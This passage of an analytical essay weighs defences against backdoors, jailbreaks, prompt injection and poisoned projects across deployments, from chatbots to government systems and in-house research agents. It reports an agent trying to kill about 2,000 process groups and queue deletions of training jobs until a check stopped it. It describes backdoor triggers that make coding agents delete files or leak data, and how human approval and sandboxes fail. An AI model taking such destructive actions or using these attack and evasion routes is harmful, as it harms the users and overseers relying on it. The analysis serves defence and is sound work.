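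When attackers can use either a backdoor or a jailbreak, defending against both can be worth more than the combined benefits of defending against each alone, because attackers can't switch to an undefended method. Suppose again that the goal is worth 100 to the attacker, that a backdoor costs 20 and works 80% of the time, and that a jailbreak costs 1 and works 90% of the time. Attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success does 1,000 units of harm.

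| Defence | Attacker's choice | Attacker's success rate | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Jailbreak | 90% | None |
| Stops 85% of backdoors | Jailbreak | 90% | None |
| Stops 85% of jailbreaks | Backdoor | 80% | 1,000 |
| Stops 85% of both | Jailbreak | 13.5% | 7,650 |

On its own, the backdoor defence prevents no harm, so an evaluation done while jailbreaks are still easy would show no benefit. If the developer already stops 85% of jailbreaks, adding the backdoor defence prevents another 6,650 units of harm, because attackers whose jailbreaks are stopped would otherwise switch to backdoors.

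The example makes the combined defence look better than it is in two ways. First, most people who jailbreak models can't plant a backdoor, and stopping 85% of jailbreaks would reduce their success rate to 13.5% even without a backdoor defence. Second, attackers can try again. At 13.5% per attempt, five independent attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer closed the account first.

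Using one defence against both backdoors and jailbreaks also reduces the cost. A separate backdoor defence might cost 2,000 units a year, as in the earlier example. If the developer already pays for a jailbreak detector, testing it on planted triggers and adjusting it to catch them might cost only another 100 units a year. The extra work would then pay for itself if it prevented one successful attack every ten years.

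## How the answer changes with the deployment

Using one defence against both backdoors and jailbreaks saves money, but how much harm it prevents depends on where the model is deployed. The same model might answer questions on a public website, write software for a bank and summarise intelligence reports. A backdoor introduced in training would be present in all three deployments, but the damage it could do and the attacker's other options would differ.

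### One backdoor, many victims

Suppose people have installed 10,000 copies of a coding agent that contains a backdoor. In one month, 2% of the copies meet the trigger, and half of those obey it. The attacker gets

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 100 compromises

from a single planting. If the rates stay the same and nobody notices, the backdoor will have compromised about 1,140 of the copies at least once by the end of a year.

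A jailbreak works only in sessions the attacker controls, so even one that always succeeded would compromise none of these computers. At a 3% success rate, prompt injection would produce 100 compromises after the model had read the attacker's text about 3,300 times.

In the formula for the value of a defence, having more victims raises the harm per successful attack. Suppose a backdoor in 10,000 installed copies leads to 100 compromises a month, each doing 10 units of harm, for a total of 1,000 units a month. Even if the attacker has only a 10% chance of planting the backdoor, the expected loss is 100 units a month, so an audit that cost 500 units and was certain to find it would recover its cost in five months. With only 100 installed copies, the audit would take more than 40 years to recover its cost.

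More victims also mean more chances of discovery. If each compromise has a 1% chance of leading an investigator back to the model, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 100 will. If the model is hosted, its developer can then withdraw it from every customer at once. An attacker who wants the backdoor to last has to choose a rarer trigger and accept fewer victims.

### Five deployments

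| Deployment | Who supplies the input | Who could have altered the model | Attacker's other options | What the model can do | Harm that backdoor defence prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Mostly its users | Web authors, annotators, users who rate answers, insiders | Jailbreaks, open-weight models | Give forbidden help, slant answers | Little, except for slanted answers and the best-defended subjects |
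| Downloaded open-weight model | Whoever runs it | The developer and anyone who has re-uploaded it | Malicious software in other downloads | Whatever its user's software allows | None from unlocking backdoors, possibly a lot from those aimed at the user |
| Company's coding agent | Staff, code, documents, web pages | The model's developer or supplier, web authors | Prompt injection, poisoned software projects, malicious extensions | Run commands, read passwords, change code | A lot, once the company controls outside code and text |
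| Government system | Officials and internal documents | Foreign states, insiders, officials with influence over developers | Spying, hacking, bribery | Slant analysis, leak secrets, fail in combat | A lot |
| Research agents inside an AI developer | Researchers and other agents | Insiders, earlier AI systems | Replacing the model, editing code | Alter later models | Potentially the most, once nobody can replace the model unnoticed |

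The sceptical argument is strongest for the public chatbot, because a user who wants forbidden help can usually jailbreak it or switch to an open-weight model. The chatbot can also do little harm directly. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, code that Claude writes on its public website runs in a temporary container on the company's servers and cannot access the user's own files.

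Slanted answers are the main exception, and users could help cause them. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who coax biased answers out of a chatbot and give them a thumbs-up, so that a developer who trains on the ratings gradually shifts the model toward that bias. They consider broad political bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because a tester can find it by asking about the same sensitive topics many times. Removing it is harder, partly because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. For most chatbots, then, regular tests for bias are probably more useful than an elaborate search for triggers.

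### Downloaded models whose refusals are already gone

Anyone who wants an open-weight model without refusals can find one ready-made, such as an "abliterated" model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The count covers January 2024 to early March 2026. After a free tool made it possible to remove refusals with a single command in late 2025, new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

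The choice of models is also wide. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examined ten base models and found that other people had already published versions of nine of them with refusals removed.

An unlocking backdoor adds almost nothing to an uncensored model. Removing refusals doesn't work completely, and an earlier study that 10a Labs cites found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. But someone who meets a refusal can try another model, and has no reason to search for a backdoor trigger that someone else planted.

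The answer is different for a backdoor aimed at the person who downloads the model, because that person is trusting whoever altered it. In 10a Labs' survey, 61% of the makers had published only one altered model, so there is little record to judge them by. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one maker's 192 original models. A backdoor in one of those originals would probably have spread to its copies, although compression might weaken it. The survey counted these models but did not test them for backdoors.

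Copies also make a backdoor hard to recall. When Hugging Face no longer hosts an original, its copies remain available under other accounts and on other sites. Programs built on the model may keep using it as well. Of the 1,643 applications 10a Labs found on GitHub, a site for sharing code, 499 relied on a single family of uncensored models called Dolphin. (Some of the victims would get little sympathy, since 10a Labs classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious.)

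Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, show why a careful user might choose a backdoored model on merit. They backdoored two open-weight coding models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and then used reinforcement learning to repair the damage to their ordinary abilities. The smaller one then scored lower than a clean version on a test of fixing software (40.9% against 42.9%) but higher on a test of command-line work (35.6% against 31.0%), so a user who compared command-line scores would have picked the backdoored model.

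The easiest protection is to download the model from its original developer and compare checksums, which rules out tampering by an anonymous uploader. People who want an uncensored model usually can't do this, because the original developer doesn't publish one. A scanner such as Microsoft's is more useful to them, as is running the model on a computer that holds nothing worth stealing.

### A company's coding agent

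The models in *Kerkoporta* were built to attack someone running a coding agent. The trigger sits in text the agent reads while it works, such as a file or a command's output. The planted response is a command that deletes the user's files, steals data or gives the attacker remote control. On software projects unlike those in the smaller model's training, the trigger produced the planted response up to 96.2% of the time, and repairing the model's abilities did not weaken the backdoor.

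An attacker who publishes a backdoored model can't choose who downloads it or which agent program they run it in, but the backdoor can still work in programs it wasn't designed for. Syros and colleagues designed their backdoors for Claude Code, where they worked 97% and 91% of the time. Without any adaptation, they worked 74% and 77% of the time in a program called Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. Syros and colleagues also made versions that responded to the trigger only in Claude Code and never in Pi. A company should therefore test a model inside the program its staff will use, because a backdoor may not show up in a different one.

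An attacker who can place a trigger in a company's files can often place something more directly harmful there. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) hid harmful code in copies of public software projects and gave ordinary tasks to agents with unaltered models. The code ran in 65% of cases with Claude Code and in about 75% with the two most vulnerable agent programs. A filter for hidden instructions may find nothing, as with Rehberger's attack on Claude Code.

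These rates are for attacks that an automated system had already practised against the same agent, averaging five to eight tries per project. In one set of tests, a single unpractised attempt to steal data worked only 2.9% of the time. But the attacker practises on their own computer, where the victim can't see the failures, so the higher rates are a better guide to how often a patient attacker would succeed.

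For attackers targeting a company whose agents open outside projects freely, poisoning a project is a serious alternative to a backdoor. In the earlier example, attackers preferred the cheaper path once it worked more than 61% of the time, and the success rate here is 65%. The costs in that example were invented, but poisoning a project is surely less trouble than altering a model and persuading the right company to adopt it. Such a company should control outside code before it works on backdoor defenses.

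Once a company's agents work only on approved code, an attacker has a harder time planting a trigger or a poisoned project. But a backdoor still works if its trigger occurs in the company's own work, such as the company's name in a file path. Checking where the model came from and testing it for backdoors can then prevent a lot of harm.

### Government systems

A foreign intelligence service would gain little by jailbreaking a model that another country's officials use. It wants the model to mislead those officials or fail at a chosen moment. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could make analysts underestimate an adversary or slant the briefings that policymakers read. They cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

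The service's real alternatives are the ones it has always had, such as recruiting an official or breaking into a network. These are strong, but each usually reaches one office at a time, while a model can reach many. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that agencies and congressional offices largely use the same few commercial models. A small change to how a model orders policy options could therefore affect work across the whole government, and it would be less conspicuous than a stolen file.

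Banerjee and Aarne would protect these models in four ways: secure the systems that train and run them, audit the data, audit the finished model, and restrict and monitor the deployed model in case the audits missed something. They consider all four underdeveloped and make four recommendations to the US government.

The first is to pay for mock attacks on AI developers. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the developers' systems, while private specialists would try to plant backdoors in test copies of models. One or two companies would volunteer at first. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The program would be modeled on a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team exposed weaknesses in military networks using only publicly available tools.

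Another recommendation is for NIST to write voluntary security standards with three levels. The lowest would protect against attackers with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million, the middle one against about 100 people and $10 million, and the highest against a state that can commit 1,000 people and close to $1 billion over several years. The other two recommendations are a centre where developers and security agencies can share information about attacks, with legal protection for companies that do so, and research programmes on detecting tampering, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted models.

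The mock attacks look like the best place to begin, because they would measure the chance that an attacker can plant a backdoor. Every estimate of a backdoor defence's value depends on that chance, and outsiders have no good figure for it at the leading developers. However, Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test the poisoning of web text, because the poison has to survive a full training run and a successful test could ruin a very expensive model.

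The attacker could also be inside the government. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the bodies now able to check government models for hidden loyalties all belong to the executive branch, which has good reason to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company but much less reason to look for loyalty to itself. The executive branch also has influence over developers through contracts, export licences and antitrust enforcement, so a company might adjust its model to please officials without being asked. The foundation wants Congress to create an independent evaluator, perhaps inside the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress.

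This is an argument from incentives, and the foundation cites no case of an administration planting a loyalty in a model. Still, it exposes a weakness in the plan for mock attacks, which intelligence agencies would help run and whose results would be classified. Lamerton and Roger's audits found little when they worked only by questioning models, so an independent evaluator would need access to the models' parameters and training data to be of much use.

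Agencies can also reduce their dependence on any one model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest in a footnote that agencies buy models from several developers and use each developer's model to check the others' work. An attacker would then have to compromise more than one developer or find a flaw that the other models fail to detect.

### Research agents inside an AI developer

An agent that helps build the next model can do harm that continues after the agent is no longer used. As with other insider threats, the developer should first prevent anyone from replacing the model unnoticed.

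Incidents at AI developers show how much power these agents already have. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped the commands. No backdoor was involved, but a backdoored agent in the same position would have had the same access.

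Tests before deployment may not reveal how an agent behaves over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model for long-running work failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it with new tests and monitoring of whole runs instead of single steps. Short tests could also miss a backdoor trigger that appears only late in a long task.

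According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI has since required programs that run model-written code to operate in stronger sandboxes, which are environments with restricted access to anything outside them. The company also changed its network boundaries so that one compromised program cannot reach the internet or internal networks on its own.

These walls can stop an agent from destroying a training run or copying a model out of the company. They are much less effective at stopping it from adding a poisoned example to the training data it is supposed to write. Passing a secret loyalty to a successor this way is still a theoretical risk, but it could do far more harm than a backdoor in any of the other four deployments.

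### When limits are the better investment

A company can limit an agent's access without knowing whether its model has a backdoor. If a password never enters the agent's sandbox, no backdoor, prompt injection, careless user or model mistake can make the agent leak it.

In a mock attack in February 2026, Anthropic learned the value of limiting which files an agent can read and where it can send data. A researcher sent an employee what looked like a routine request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so there was no obvious reason to treat it as suspicious. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the password file out of Claude's reach would have stopped the theft every time.

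*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre and five agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, says the risk an agent can introduce depends directly on its permissions. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate.

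Asking a person to approve each action is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests. It then hired 1,053 professional testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

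If those rates applied to the 100 monthly compromises in the earlier example, human approval would miss about 86 of them and the automated check would miss 11. But an attacker who designs a backdoor can choose a command that looks routine, so the check would probably miss more than that. A sandbox can block unnecessary connections no matter how routine the command looks. Anthropic's sandbox also cut requests for approval by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it.

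Suppose a company's agents cause 300 harmful incidents a year, 100 each from backdoors, injections and ordinary errors, and each incident does 10 units of harm. For 400 units, the company can buy either a search for backdoors that prevents half of the backdoor incidents or limits that reduce the harm from every incident by 60%.

| Purchase | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
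| Search for backdoors | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Limits on the agents | 1,800 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Both | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

The search is worth buying on its own, but not once the limits are in place, because each backdoor incident it prevented would then have done only 4 units of harm. If the agents need nearly all their access to do their jobs, the search becomes the better purchase. Limits that reduced harm by only 10% would prevent 300 units and cost more than they saved, while the search would still prevent 500.

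Limits also have gaps. Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, must connect to the company's servers to work, so Anthropic allowed that connection. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent use it to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic has since closed the gap. Isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent, so customers had to rely on records they could fetch afterwards.

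For most companies with coding agents, limits on the agents should still come before an expensive search for triggers. Those limits help less when the harm is in the work itself, such as a slanted briefing, a subtle flaw in code that a programmer requested or a poisoned training example. The national agencies avoid much of this problem by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A government that uses agents to analyse intelligence, or a developer that uses them to write training data, has gone beyond that advice and needs to know whether it can trust the model.
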